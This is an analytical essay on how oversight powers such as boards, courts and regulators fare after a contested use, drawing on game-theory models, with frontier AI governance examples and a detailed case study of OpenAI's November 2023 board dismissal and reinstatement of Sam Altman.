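# What happens to an oversight power after its first contested use

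## What an oversight power is and when its use is contested

An oversight power is a recognised right to stop, correct, publicly judge or remove the people who run an organisation or a state. A board of directors holds one over its chief executive, a constitutional court over a government, and a banking supervisor over a bank. The holder of the power is the overseer, and the person, company or government subject to it is the overseen party. In daily practice the overseen party is usually stronger, because it has the staff, the money and the information. Eventually an overseer acts against a party that fights back, and sometimes that party gets the decision undone. The question is whether the power is then stronger or weaker the next time someone needs it.

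*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". On that view, even a defeated attempt to use the authority has some value, because it shows that an overseer was willing to act. But the overseen party also learns from the defeat that resistance works, and the next overseer learns what consequences acting can bring.

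The answer matters for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's 2025 law on these developers, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ computing operations for a single model. Such a company might promise to pause because its models can become dangerous before anyone has built safeguards for them, and a pause would give people time to build those safeguards. Someone then has to hold the company to its promise despite pressure from rivals and investors to keep going.

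### Kinds of oversight power

Oversight powers differ in what the overseer can do without anyone else's help. The bluntest is the power to dismiss. For example, a nonprofit controls OpenAI, the company that develops ChatGPT. Under a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove them. Dismissal changes who decides, but it leaves every decision, including the one that caused the dispute, to the successor.

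A power to block stops one act but leaves the leaders in place. The same memorandum confirms that the Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit's board, can halt the release of a model even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give two more familiar examples. Before a rocket launch, the controllers ask every station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord that stops the whole factory, and nobody may punish the worker for pulling it. Without that protection, workers would not use the cord.

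Courts, and a few bodies modelled on them, issue binding rulings on what the overseen party has already done. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions about users' posts. The charter of the Oversight Board (2023) requires Meta to carry out the board's ruling on a case unless doing so could break the law. The board's opinions on Meta's general policies are advice that Meta must consider but may refuse.

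Most ethics boards can only advise. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) identified Meta's board as the only one with binding powers and predicted that many companies would oppose creating another because it would take power away from them. Advisers can also publish their advice, or resign and explain why. Employees can do the same. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, resigned in September 2026 and said that AI laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Neither advice nor resignation meets these writers' definition of control, which requires the ability to prevent or interrupt an action. Both can still make an action more damaging for the people who take it. But each person can resign only once, and doing so removes from the organisation someone who was prepared to object.

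The last kind is binding oneself in advance. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks from its models. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle behind it as "if-then" commitments, under which stricter safeguards must be in place if a model reaches a certain level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, a pledge it dropped in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who likened the old rule to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", after Ulysses, who had his sailors bind him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Unlike Ulysses, whose crew had orders to ignore him, a company that binds itself can release itself, because it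 is both the overseer and the overseen party.

Outsiders raised much the same objection when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for a slower pace that September (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that risk prevention needed time to keep up, but that pacing did not mean halting. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied by asking whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. The usual remedy is entrenchment, which is protection that stops the overseen party from abolishing or rewriting a power on its own. Meta's charter has some of this protection, since an amendment needs the agreement of Meta, a majority of the Oversight Board and a majority of the trustees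 who fund it.

Many overseers hold several of these powers, ranging from mild to severe. A bank supervisor can start with a letter and escalate to withdrawing the bank's licence. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, supervisors use the milder powers a thousand times for every use of the most severe one. The milder powers depend on the most severe one, because a warning has little force once its recipient knows that no order will follow. If a use of the most severe power is reversed, most of the damage could therefore come from executives no longer taking private warnings seriously, which outsiders would never see.

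### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide under a law, charter or contract, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In one of its examples, an outside examiner on a thesis jury has every right to reject the thesis. If she first gets involved when the thesis is finished, however, she has no time to find out what is wrong with it. She usually has to let it through, so the candidate, who has no vote, has in effect made the decision.

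Their model shows how this happens even when everyone behaves sensibly. A principal holds the formal authority and an agent proposes projects. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*; each can raise the odds by working harder, at a cost. An informed principal picks her favourite project, worth *B* to her. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because on average it still brings her *αB*, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Choosing blindly would be worse. With *g*(*E*) as the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is

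*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*).

The agent holds real authority whenever he is informed and the principal is not. If the principal is informed with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*, this happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. For example, if the principal is informed 20 per cent of the time and the agent 90 per cent, the agent decides 72 per cent of the time, even though he has no formal authority.

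Company boards are somewhat like the examiner, in that directors rely heavily on information from the executives they are supposed to oversee, as *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) observes. Formal oversight is also limited at many AI developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve companies and found that a board-level risk committee provided oversight at only three, and that at most of the companies the chief executive had wide discretion over whether to go ahead.

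Contested use of an oversight power can make the information problem worse. Aghion and Tirole show that when interests diverge enough, an agent may share less with a principal who has formal authority, for fear of how she will use the information. An executive who has survived one attempt at removal therefore has reason to be guarded with the next board.

The model overstates overseers' power in one respect, because it assumes that an informed principal can overrule the agent and end the matter. In a real dispute, an overseer may have all the information it needs and make a decision, only for employees, investors or a government to refuse to go along. Real authority therefore has to include getting the decision carried out as well as making it. Aghion and Tirole come close to this point when they mention a variant of the model in which the principal's choice can hurt the agent badly and the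 agent may quit.

### Contested uses and how they end

The use of an oversight power is contested when the overseen party or its allies openly resist it, for example by refusing to obey, threatening to leave, or trying to change the rules under which the overseer acted. Complaints alone do not count. Alter, Gathii and Helfer (2016), in *Backlash against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa*, found that most supposed backlashes against international courts amounted to little more than criticism, speeches and proposals that nobody seriously pursued. They studied three that went further. In each, an African government responded to an unwelcome ruling with a formal proposal to abolish a regional court, narrow its powers or tighten the discipline of its judges.

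It also matters what the resisters are disputing. A chief executive may say that the board dismissed him on bad evidence, or that such a board should have no right to dismiss anyone. In *International Norm Disputes*, Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) studied a similar difference in disputes over rules of conduct between states. They found that rules tended to weaken when challengers attacked their basic validity, but held up when challengers disputed only how to apply them, provided that dispute did not become permanent. Extending this finding to company boards is a plausible analogy.

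A contested use can end in five ways:

- The decision stands. The overseen party objects, loses and complies.
- The overseer, or whoever has taken its place, revokes the decision. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and he was back within days.
- The overseen party ignores the decision or outlasts it. Ignoring is open defiance. Outlasting takes only delay, until the overseer's term runs out or the decision no longer matters.
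- The overseer trades the decision for conditions. The California Attorney General made a bargain of this shape with OpenAI in 2025, agreeing not to object to the company's restructuring in return for commitments about nonprofit control and safety, although there the bargain headed off an objection instead of undoing one.
- The decision stands, but the overseers lose their places to people whom the overseen party finds easier to live with.

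Revoking, ignoring or outlasting a decision, or trading it for conditions, counts as a reversal because the decision no longer has its effect. Trades are the hardest to judge. If the conditions deliver what the overseer originally wanted, the power has achieved its purpose and withdrawing the decision is a formality. If the conditions are vague or nobody checks them, the overseen party has escaped the decision by giving up little.

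### Four questions to ask afterwards

The ending describes the fate of one decision. The fate of the power is a separate matter, and four questions bring it out:

1. Did the written power survive?
2. Did the overseers keep their seats?
3. Did anyone use the power again?
4. Did the overseen party comply afterwards?

The West African case in Alter and colleagues shows how much the answers can differ. In June 2008 the court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, found the Gambia responsible for torture and ordered it to release a journalist, Ebrima Manneh, and pay him $100,000. The Gambia had ignored the proceedings, and it refused to comply with the judgment. A second journalist, Musa Saidykhan, brought a similar suit from exile. The government called the suit an affront to its sovereignty, but in June 2009 the court rejected all its objections. That September the Gambia proposed six amendments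 to the court's powers. One would have required complainants to exhaust their national courts first, and the president controlled the Gambia's courts. Human rights groups publicised the plan and filed an emergency suit against it. A committee of legal experts advised against the amendments, the region's justice ministers agreed, and the Gambia dropped the plan.

The court's written power was unchanged, none of the six amendments targeted the judges' seats, and the court had used its power a second time against the same government. But The Gambia still had not obeyed the first judgment, so Manneh's family might not have seen the outcome as a win for the court, even though the treaty text suggested one.

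Other contested rulings had different results. After a ruling on an election to the regional legislature, Kenya tried to abolish the East African Court of Justice and remove its Kenyan judges. It failed at both, but the member states added an appellate division with more conservative judges, strict time limits for complaints and new rules for removing judges. The original judges stayed, but the new division could overrule them. After a tribunal in Southern Africa ruled for white farmers whose land Zimbabwe had seized, Zimbabwe persuaded its neighbours to suspend the tribunal and its judges, and later to end its power to hear private complaints.

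The answers can differ because each depends on different people, who want different things and don't have to act together. Legislators, shareholders or treaty members can rewrite the text. Whoever makes appointments controls the seats. The overseers decide whether to act again, and the overseen party decides whether to comply.

The question about renewed use needs the most care. An overseer may leave its strongest power unused because warnings are enough, or because it no longer dares to use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers and had raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years, but Rosenbacke and colleagues note that it never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. We can therefore learn little from disuse until we know whether the overseer had occasion to use the power. Compliance can mislead in a similar way, because an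 overseen party will readily obey an overseer that has stopped asking for anything difficult.

An account of a contested use should state separately what was strengthened and what was weakened. After a defeat, reformers can write a clearer and broader power into a charter while the people who were willing to use it leave, so that formal authority grows but real authority probably shrinks. Judging the change in real authority requires a baseline, and there is seldom a good one from before the first contested use, because nobody yet knew how much resistance the power could withstand. A reversal may therefore have weakened the power or only exposed an existing weakness.

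## How one reversal changes what everyone expects next time

Most of the time an oversight power works without anyone using it. A chief executive who expects the board to block a plan does not propose it. In *Man and His Government* (1963), Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions, meaning that people adjust their conduct in advance to what they think a power-holder would do. The power therefore depends on what people expect the overseer to do, and a reversal gives them all new evidence, including other companies under the same overseer and the overseer's successor.

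When an overseer's decision is reversed, observers may conclude that the overseer is weak and that defying it works. Its supporters may instead conclude that they have to act together next time. Some scholars of courts give less weight to any single defeat and look at the pattern of decisions over years, while an old legal idea holds that never using a power is the greater danger. These theories have conflicting implications for an overseer who expects a fight.

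### Revealed weakness

Economists worked out the logic of reputation using a puzzle posed by the game theorist Reinhard Selten. A chain-store monopolist has a shop in each of several towns, and in one town after another a possible competitor decides whether to enter. If the competitor enters, the monopolist can give way and share the market or fight a price war. The competitor earns 0 if it stays out, *b* if it enters and the monopolist gives way, and *b* − 1 if it enters and the monopolist fights, where *b* is between 0 and 1. The monopolist earns *a*, which is more than 1, if the competitor stays out, 0 if the monopolist gives way, and −1 if it fights.

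The monopolist gives way in the last town because there are no later entrants to deter. Everyone can foresee this, so fighting in the second-to-last town is pointless too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. Every competitor therefore enters and the monopolist never fights, even though common sense suggests fighting the early entrants to deter the later ones.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, avoided this conclusion by assuming that entrants see a small probability that the monopolist is "strong", meaning that it would rather fight than give way. A weak monopolist then has a reason to imitate a strong one. In oversight, the overseer corresponds to the monopolist and the overseen parties to the entrants. Entering corresponds to defying an order, and fighting to insisting on it.

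Suppose *b* is 1/2 and the entrants put the chance of a strong monopolist at 10 per cent. They all stay out until only three towns are left, because until then even a weak monopolist would fight to protect its reputation. The next entrant then enters, and a weak monopolist fights with probability 1/3. If the monopolist fights, the entrants' belief that it is strong rises from 10 to 25 per cent, and if it gives way, that belief drops to zero. Even with a starting belief of only one in a thousand, entrants stay out as long as more than ten towns remain.

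The drop to zero is the harshest form of the revealed-weakness theory. In the model, a strong monopolist never gives way, so a single retreat convinces entrants that the monopolist is weak, and they ignore any later toughness. Kreps and Wilson acknowledge that this last assumption is partly their own choice. The model would also be consistent if a monopolist that fought after a retreat regained some of its reputation.

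Paul Milgrom observed that a reputation can survive even when every entrant privately knows the monopolist is weak, as long as the entrants are unsure whether the others know it too, and Milgrom and Roberts (1982) developed the argument. By this reasoning, a quiet retreat does less damage than a public one, so an overseer who expects to lose has good reason to settle in private. A monopolist that cares little enough about future earnings gives way to the first entrant, because a reputation would be worth less to it than the fight would cost. An overseer near the end of its term is in a similar position, and we should expect overseen parties to test it then.

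The overseen party can have a reputation too. When Kreps and Wilson made the monopolist unsure about a single repeat entrant, the contest became a game of chicken in which each side accepted losses round after round, hoping the other would give way first. An executive who has outlasted one board may therefore face less resistance from the next, whatever people think of its members.

But in these models, overseers choose whether to give way, and only weak ones do. If an overseer insists on its order and others refuse to carry it out, the defeat reveals less about the overseer than a retreat would, although outside observers may not be able to tell the two apart.

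### Supporters who learn to act together

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treated the defence of citizens' rights against officials as a coordination problem. In his account, officials respect a limit on their power when doing so is in their interest, which depends on how citizens would respond to a breach. Citizens find it hard to agree on a response because their situations differ.

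Suppose two groups support an overseer and can restore its decision only if both resist. Each group loses 1 by resisting and gains 3 if the decision is restored, so each gains 2 overall if both resist. A group that resists alone loses 1, and if neither resists, neither gains anything. Each group should therefore resist only if it thinks the chance that the other will join in is above one third. Two groups that care equally about the decision can both fail to resist because each doubts that the other will.

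A public and unmistakable breach could raise those expectations, because each group sees it and knows that the other has seen it. This extends Weingast's theory to reversals, and it depends on the groups agreeing that a breach has taken place. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, studied how ordinary people enforce rules without a central authority, by withdrawing cooperation or damaging a violator's reputation. They argue that this kind of enforcement needs a common standard of what deserves punishment, and an institution that can state it clearly, openly and consistently. If half of an overseer's supporters think its original decision was improper, its reversal won't unite them.

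The benefit may therefore arrive late, after someone has written the standard down. Weingast (2005) observed in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* that constitutions often come out of crises, and he says in a passage on Econlib that creating a standard people can rally around typically requires a pact between rival elites. Magna Carta is an example if *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* is right that the charter effectively constrained government only in its reissued form. On this theory, a defeated overseer can end up with more power than before if its supporters use the defeat to agree on what they will resist.

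The overseen party's allies can coordinate as well. Because a dismissal or stop order is public, they can use it as a cue to act, and they may see it as the breach. In coordination theory, the advantage goes to whichever side has the clearer common standard and members who are more confident that others will turn up.

### Authority built case by case

In *The Role of Constitutional Courts in the Establishment and Maintenance of Democratic Systems of Government* (2001), Epstein, Knight and Shvetsova modelled how a new court gains authority over politicians who could ignore or punish it. In the model, a president and two chambers of parliament each have a preferred policy, but they would accept a range of rulings they dislike because attacking the court would do them more harm than good. One member of the German parliament told the political scientist Georg Vanberg that in a serious confrontation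 with the constitutional court "one could easily get a bloody nose". Politicians accept a wider range of rulings when the case matters less to them, when the court has ruled clearly in that area before, when the public agrees with the ruling and when the public trusts the court.

A ruling is safe where all the ranges overlap. In the authors' illustration, they overlap on how much power the regions should have but not on how to divide power between president and parliament, so a prudent new court would take cases on the first question and avoid the second. If the court stays within the overlap, the politicians comply, public trust grows and the ranges widen, so it can later rule on matters that would have been too dangerous at first. The ranges shrink if it repeatedly rules outside the overlap.

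In this theory, an overseer's standing depends on its accumulated record, so one reversal should hurt an established overseer much less than a new one. A body that begins by using its most severe power in its most divisive case is in the worst position. Unlike the harshest reputation model, the theory allows an overseer to recover by making smaller decisions that the overseen party can tolerate. But an overseer that only makes such decisions may never stop anything important.

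Carrubba and Gabel (2013), in *Courts, Compliance, and the Quest for Legitimacy in International Law*, describe the same circle, in which compliance makes a court more legitimate and legitimacy brings more compliance. Carrubba had modelled this kind of growth in 2009. In their joint model, which concerns how compliance starts, an international court can help governments keep an agreement in the ways they wanted when they made it, but cannot push them beyond that. Trochev (2008), who studied Russia's constitutional court, also doubts that authority grows steadily. He found that courts that depend on their reputation flourish only where a capable state supports them.

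### Powers nobody uses

Desuetude is the legal term for the lapse of a rule through long disuse. In some legal systems, a statute can lose all force this way. More often, the rule formally survives, but people come to regard using it as improper. For example, no British monarch has refused assent to a bill since Queen Anne in 1708.

Reputation theory does not support the idea that disuse alone weakens a power. When nobody challenges the monopolist in Kreps and Wilson's model, the entrants learn nothing, so their beliefs don't change. In the model, a power unused for forty years would deter as well as it did on the first day. A power weakens during disuse only if something else changes. The people who saw the last use may retire, or the overseer's staff may forget how to carry out an order. The common standard that Hadfield and Weingast describe can also shift, until even the overseer's natural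 supporters would see using the power as a breach of that standard.

If powers decay through neglect, an overseer should use its power from time to time even at some risk of losing, because a failed attempt at least reminds people that the power exists. The revealed-weakness theory implies instead that an overseer that doubts its own strength should leave the power unused, because a failed attempt would reveal a weakness that others could otherwise only guess at.

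### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much a single reversal can change, and what could offset it. Suppose the overseen party obeys an order when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Here *p* is the probability the party assigns to the overseer being strong, *L* is the loss it expects from defying a strong overseer, and *c* is the loss from obeying. For simplicity, defying a weak overseer brings no loss. At the start, *p* is 0.6, *L* is 10, and *c* is 4 for an ordinary order. The party obeys because its expected loss from defying, *pL*, is 6, which is more than 4.

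Then the overseer gives an unusually costly order, with *c* at 7. The party resists, because 6 is less than 7. In such contests a strong overseer suffers a reversal 20 per cent of the time and a weak one 90 per cent. The probability that the overseer is strong and suffers a reversal is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the probability that it is weak and suffers one is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If a reversal follows, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a new belief of

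0.12 / (0.12 + 0.36) = 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25.

At the next ordinary order, the party compares 2.5 with 4 and defies the order. A costly order stands in 80 per cent of strong cases and 10 per cent of weak ones, so if this one had stood, the belief would have risen to 0.48 / 0.52, or about 0.92.

| Situation | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* | Response to an order that costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the contest | 0.60 | 10 | 6.0 | Obeys |
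| After a reversal | 0.25 | 10 | 2.5 | Defies |
| After a reversal, when reform doubles the loss | 0.25 | 20 | 5.0 | Obeys |
| If the costly order had stood | 0.92 | 10 | 9.2 | Obeys |

Reform can thus restore obedience without restoring confidence in the overseer. Here, any *L* above 16 would be enough. But a second reversal on the same odds would lower *p* to about 0.07, and *L* would then have to exceed 58 before the party obeyed an ordinary order.

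How far *p* falls depends on how well a reversal distinguishes strong overseers from weak ones. If this contest was so hard that even a strong overseer would have lost it 60 per cent of the time, *p* falls only to 0.5 and the party still obeys, by 5 to 4. So it matters whether people see a defeat as a freak event or as typical. If they instead believe that a strong overseer never loses, a reversal takes *p* to zero, as in Kreps and Wilson's model. Reform then has no effect, because any penalty multiplied by a *p* of zero is zero.

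A defeated overseer can also rebuild gradually, starting with small orders, because with *p* at 0.25 and *L* at 10 the party will still obey any order that costs less than 2.5. Each small order that stands raises *p* only slightly, since a weak overseer's small orders usually stand too. If they stand 95 per cent of the time for a strong overseer and 85 per cent for a weak one, it takes seven in a row to lift *p* above 0.4, the level at which the party obeys an ordinary order again. One costly order that stood would raise *p* further, from 0.25 to about 0.73, but the party would put the chance of its standing at little better than one in four.

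Disuse would lower *p* even without a contest. If each year of disuse carries a 5 per cent chance that a weak overseer replaces a strong one, and no chance of the reverse, *p* would fall from 0.6 to below 0.4 in the eighth year.

The calculation assumes that the same overseer stays in place, but the winners of a dispute often choose its next members. The new members might deserve a higher *p* than the old ones or a lower one, and the overseen party may know which because it helped to pick them. The calculation also holds the rules fixed, apart from the reform that raises *L*, and a single number for strength cannot describe a power that becomes both narrower and safer. After Russia's president suspended the constitutional court in 1993, a 1994 law removed some of its powers and added others, yet Epstein and colleagues report that the court was more respected afterwards.

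The calculation also leaves out the overseer's fear of defiance. An overseer that knows *p* has fallen to 0.25 expects to be defied and may decide not to give the order. The party then learns nothing new, so *p* stays at 0.25. Revealed weakness can lead to disuse in this way, and the overseer might give no orders for years even if it is strong and would have won.

### Why visible contests are a poor sample

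These theories are hard to test against real disputes because strong powers seldom face a challenge. In Kreps and Wilson's example of a monopolist with 20 towns, the first 17 competitors stay out. The monopolist first has to fight or retreat in the eighteenth town, where it gives way 60 per cent of the time. Someone who studied only open contests would conclude that its threats usually fail, even though they had deterred the first 17 competitors.

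Open contests therefore over-represent overseers that are weak or whose strength is uncertain. This makes it even harder to tell whether a reversal weakened a power or only exposed a weakness, because the overseen party may have chosen to resist when it saw a decline coming.

Overseers and complainants also select which cases to pursue, and this distorts the record in the opposite direction. Carrubba and Gabel imagine a government that breaks its international obligations 90 times out of 100 and would obey an adverse ruling in only five of those 90 cases. People who might sue foresee defiance in 80 of the cases and don't bring them. Of the ten that reach the court, the judges foresee defiance in four and avoid ruling against the government. The court rules against the government in the other six, and it obeys five of those rulings. The observed compliance rate is therefore 83 per cent, but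 it would have been about 6 per cent if every violation had ended in an adverse ruling.

Carrubba and Gabel give a real case that may have gone this way. In 2003 France bailed out Alstom, a company with about 30,000 French employees, although EU law required it to consult the European Commission first. The Commission declared that the plan would be illegal state aid but never took France to court, and in May 2004 it approved a version of the bailout. They think it plausible that the Commission feared France would ignore a ruling. Because the court never ruled, the record contains no defiance of it.

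We can't correct for either distortion by counting more contests of the same kind, but it helps to know why each one began when it did. We learn more about the effect of a reversal from a contest that began because one side misjudged the other, or because an outside deadline forced a decision, than from one the overseen party started when it saw the overseer weaken. The quiet periods before and after are also evidence if there are records of plans the overseen party dropped because it expected an objection, or of orders the overseer drafted but never sent.

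## How a dismissal was forced back: OpenAI's board in November 2023

The fight over Sam Altman's dismissal as OpenAI's chief executive began because the board misjudged the company's employees. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, was one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman. He had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way", according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his sworn testimony in October 2025. Three days after the dismissal, most employees were threatening to leave, and on the fifth day the board gave in.

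Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI, which Musk co-founded, of abandoning its nonprofit mission. In May 2026 the jury sided with OpenAI within two hours, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported. The jurors did not have to decide whether the directors had been right about Altman, but the case brought out texts, emails and testimony that would otherwise have stayed private. Many witnesses had an interest in the story they told. Sutskever, for example, still owned an OpenAI stake worth about $7 billion when he testified, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

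### Five days

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's for-profit business, and the nonprofit's board had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president, held three of the six seats. Independent directors held the other three: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. They owned no shares, so that they could put the nonprofit's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone ahead of returns to investors. Together with Sutskever they formed a majority and could act without anyone else's consent.

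On the evening of Thursday 16 November these four told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that they planned to make her interim chief executive. GeekWire, which pieced the events together from court exhibits, reports that she had less than a day to prepare. Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI but had no seat on the board. Its executives heard the news from Murati 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. At noon on Friday the directors told Altman that he was dismissed. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the board to do its job, but gave no example. The directors also removed Brockman from the board but wanted to keep him as an employee. He resigned within hours, and so did the head of research and several others.

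By Saturday Altman was negotiating with the directors, and Microsoft's lawyers were setting up a subsidiary that could employ him and anyone who followed him. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic's leaders, in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalls that the other directors were more supportive, but the talks soon ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Microsoft might have blocked the deal anyway, since its 2019 investment had given it an effective veto over any merger.

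Murati spent her two days in the job pressing for Altman's return, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that he was ready to hire Altman and Brockman. On Monday employees published a letter saying that they might resign and join Microsoft unless every director stepped down and Altman and Brockman returned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it, including Sutskever. Also on Monday, Shear promised to hire an independent investigator, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported, but a day later he was no longer chief executive.

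On Tuesday Altman texted Nadella and two other Microsoft executives about the next board. They considered 14 candidates and vetoed at least two, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, drew a "strong, strong no", according to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*. Nadella later described Microsoft's input as suggestions. Altman proposed a board of D'Angelo, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and OpenAI announced that board and his return that night. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board.

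The directors obtained a few conditions in return for reversing their decision. The staff letter had demanded that all of them resign, but D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman returned without their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into the dismissal. In March 2024, when the investigation ended, the new board expressed full confidence in both men and gave Altman his seat back.

### Why the directors could not carry out their decision

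Nobody overruled the directors. The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal and found that they had acted within their broad discretion, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. They could have kept refusing to take Altman back, and Microsoft had no vote to remove them. But a board that can choose who runs a company still can't make anyone work for that person.

Several hundred researchers who quit together have far more effect than one who quits in protest, because they take with them the knowledge needed to train the next model. The signatories said they "may choose to resign", according to 6abc's *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*. That wording didn't commit any of them to leaving, so the count probably overstates how many would have gone. The directors could only have found out by refusing, and if the threat was real, their new chief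 executive would have had almost no company to run.

Many employees also had a lot of money at stake. Investors were about to buy shares from staff in a sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft swallows OpenAI's core team* estimated that key employees held units worth $10 million or more each, and assumed that the dismissal had ended the sale. The independent directors had no equity, so they were not under this pressure, but many of the people who had to carry out their decision were. We can't tell how much of the staff's support for Altman was loyalty and how much was money, because both were reasons to sign the letter. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his own equity that weekend.

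Microsoft's offer then removed most of the risk of leaving. The papers for the new subsidiary were ready to file on Monday morning, and staff wrote in their letter that Microsoft had assured them it had a position for every OpenAI employee. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing the team at about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. That is about $32 million for each of 770 people. Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, reports a figure of up to $29 billion from the trial.

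In the earlier example, where two groups succeed only if both resist, each needed to think the chance of the other joining in was above one third. If a guaranteed job reduces what a group gives up by resisting from 1 to 0.1, a chance of about 3 per cent is enough. With such an offer, an employee who doubted that colleagues would follow through could still sign.

Microsoft's offer also reduced what the directors could achieve by holding out. Sutskever recalls a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalls Toner replying that it would be consistent. Her answer makes sense if destroying OpenAI would also have stopped work that the directors thought unsafe in Altman's hands. But with the offer open, the same people would probably have continued that work under Altman at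 Microsoft, where the nonprofit's board had no authority.

The directors gave employees and investors little reason to take their side. Nadella testified that he could not get a clear explanation from them, and he called the episode "amateur city" (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). Yet the independent directors had a 52-page memo from Sutskever, which opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Meanwhile, McCauley heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them about an "evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Altman's supporters had a simple account of who had broken the rules, while anyone inclined to support the board had one phrase from a press release. This fits Hadfield and Weingast's theory that people need a clear and public standard before they will enforce a rule together.

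Before the vote, Sutskever sent his memo only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to end their discussions if he learned of them. Toner gave a similar reason for secrecy in a 2024 podcast, saying that Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the board before it could act. Preparing allies would have meant telling people who might warn him.

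Altman knew by Friday afternoon, so the directors' continued silence needs another explanation. Their evidence may not have been ready to publish. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever had not checked her accounts with the other people they concerned, and when a lawyer asked why, he said it had not occurred to him. If the directors had released the memo, they would have been making accusations he had not verified, and Murati, their main witness, was by then campaigning for Altman's return.

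### Where the accounts conflict

Several people who worked closely with Altman made similar complaints. Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). McCauley testified that his behaviour had caused repeated crises. Murati testified that he told one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman attributed the trouble to "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive the board (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

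The two sides described the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 differently. Toner and McCauley learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley found this extremely concerning, while Toner was not surprised, because she was used to the board not knowing much. Altman replied that the board had been discussing a chat product for months and that the release was only a "research preview" of existing technology, but he acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the directors about it.

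It is less clear whether safety played a part in the dismissal. WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development did not prompt the decision. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) noted that Toner's account at the trial resembled the one she gave in the 2024 podcast, where she also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's view of a safety review for GPT-4 Turbo, but Sutskever conceded that he knew of this only second-hand and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. The accounts are compatible if the directors thought Altman had misled people about safety checks but did not think any particular product was dangerous.

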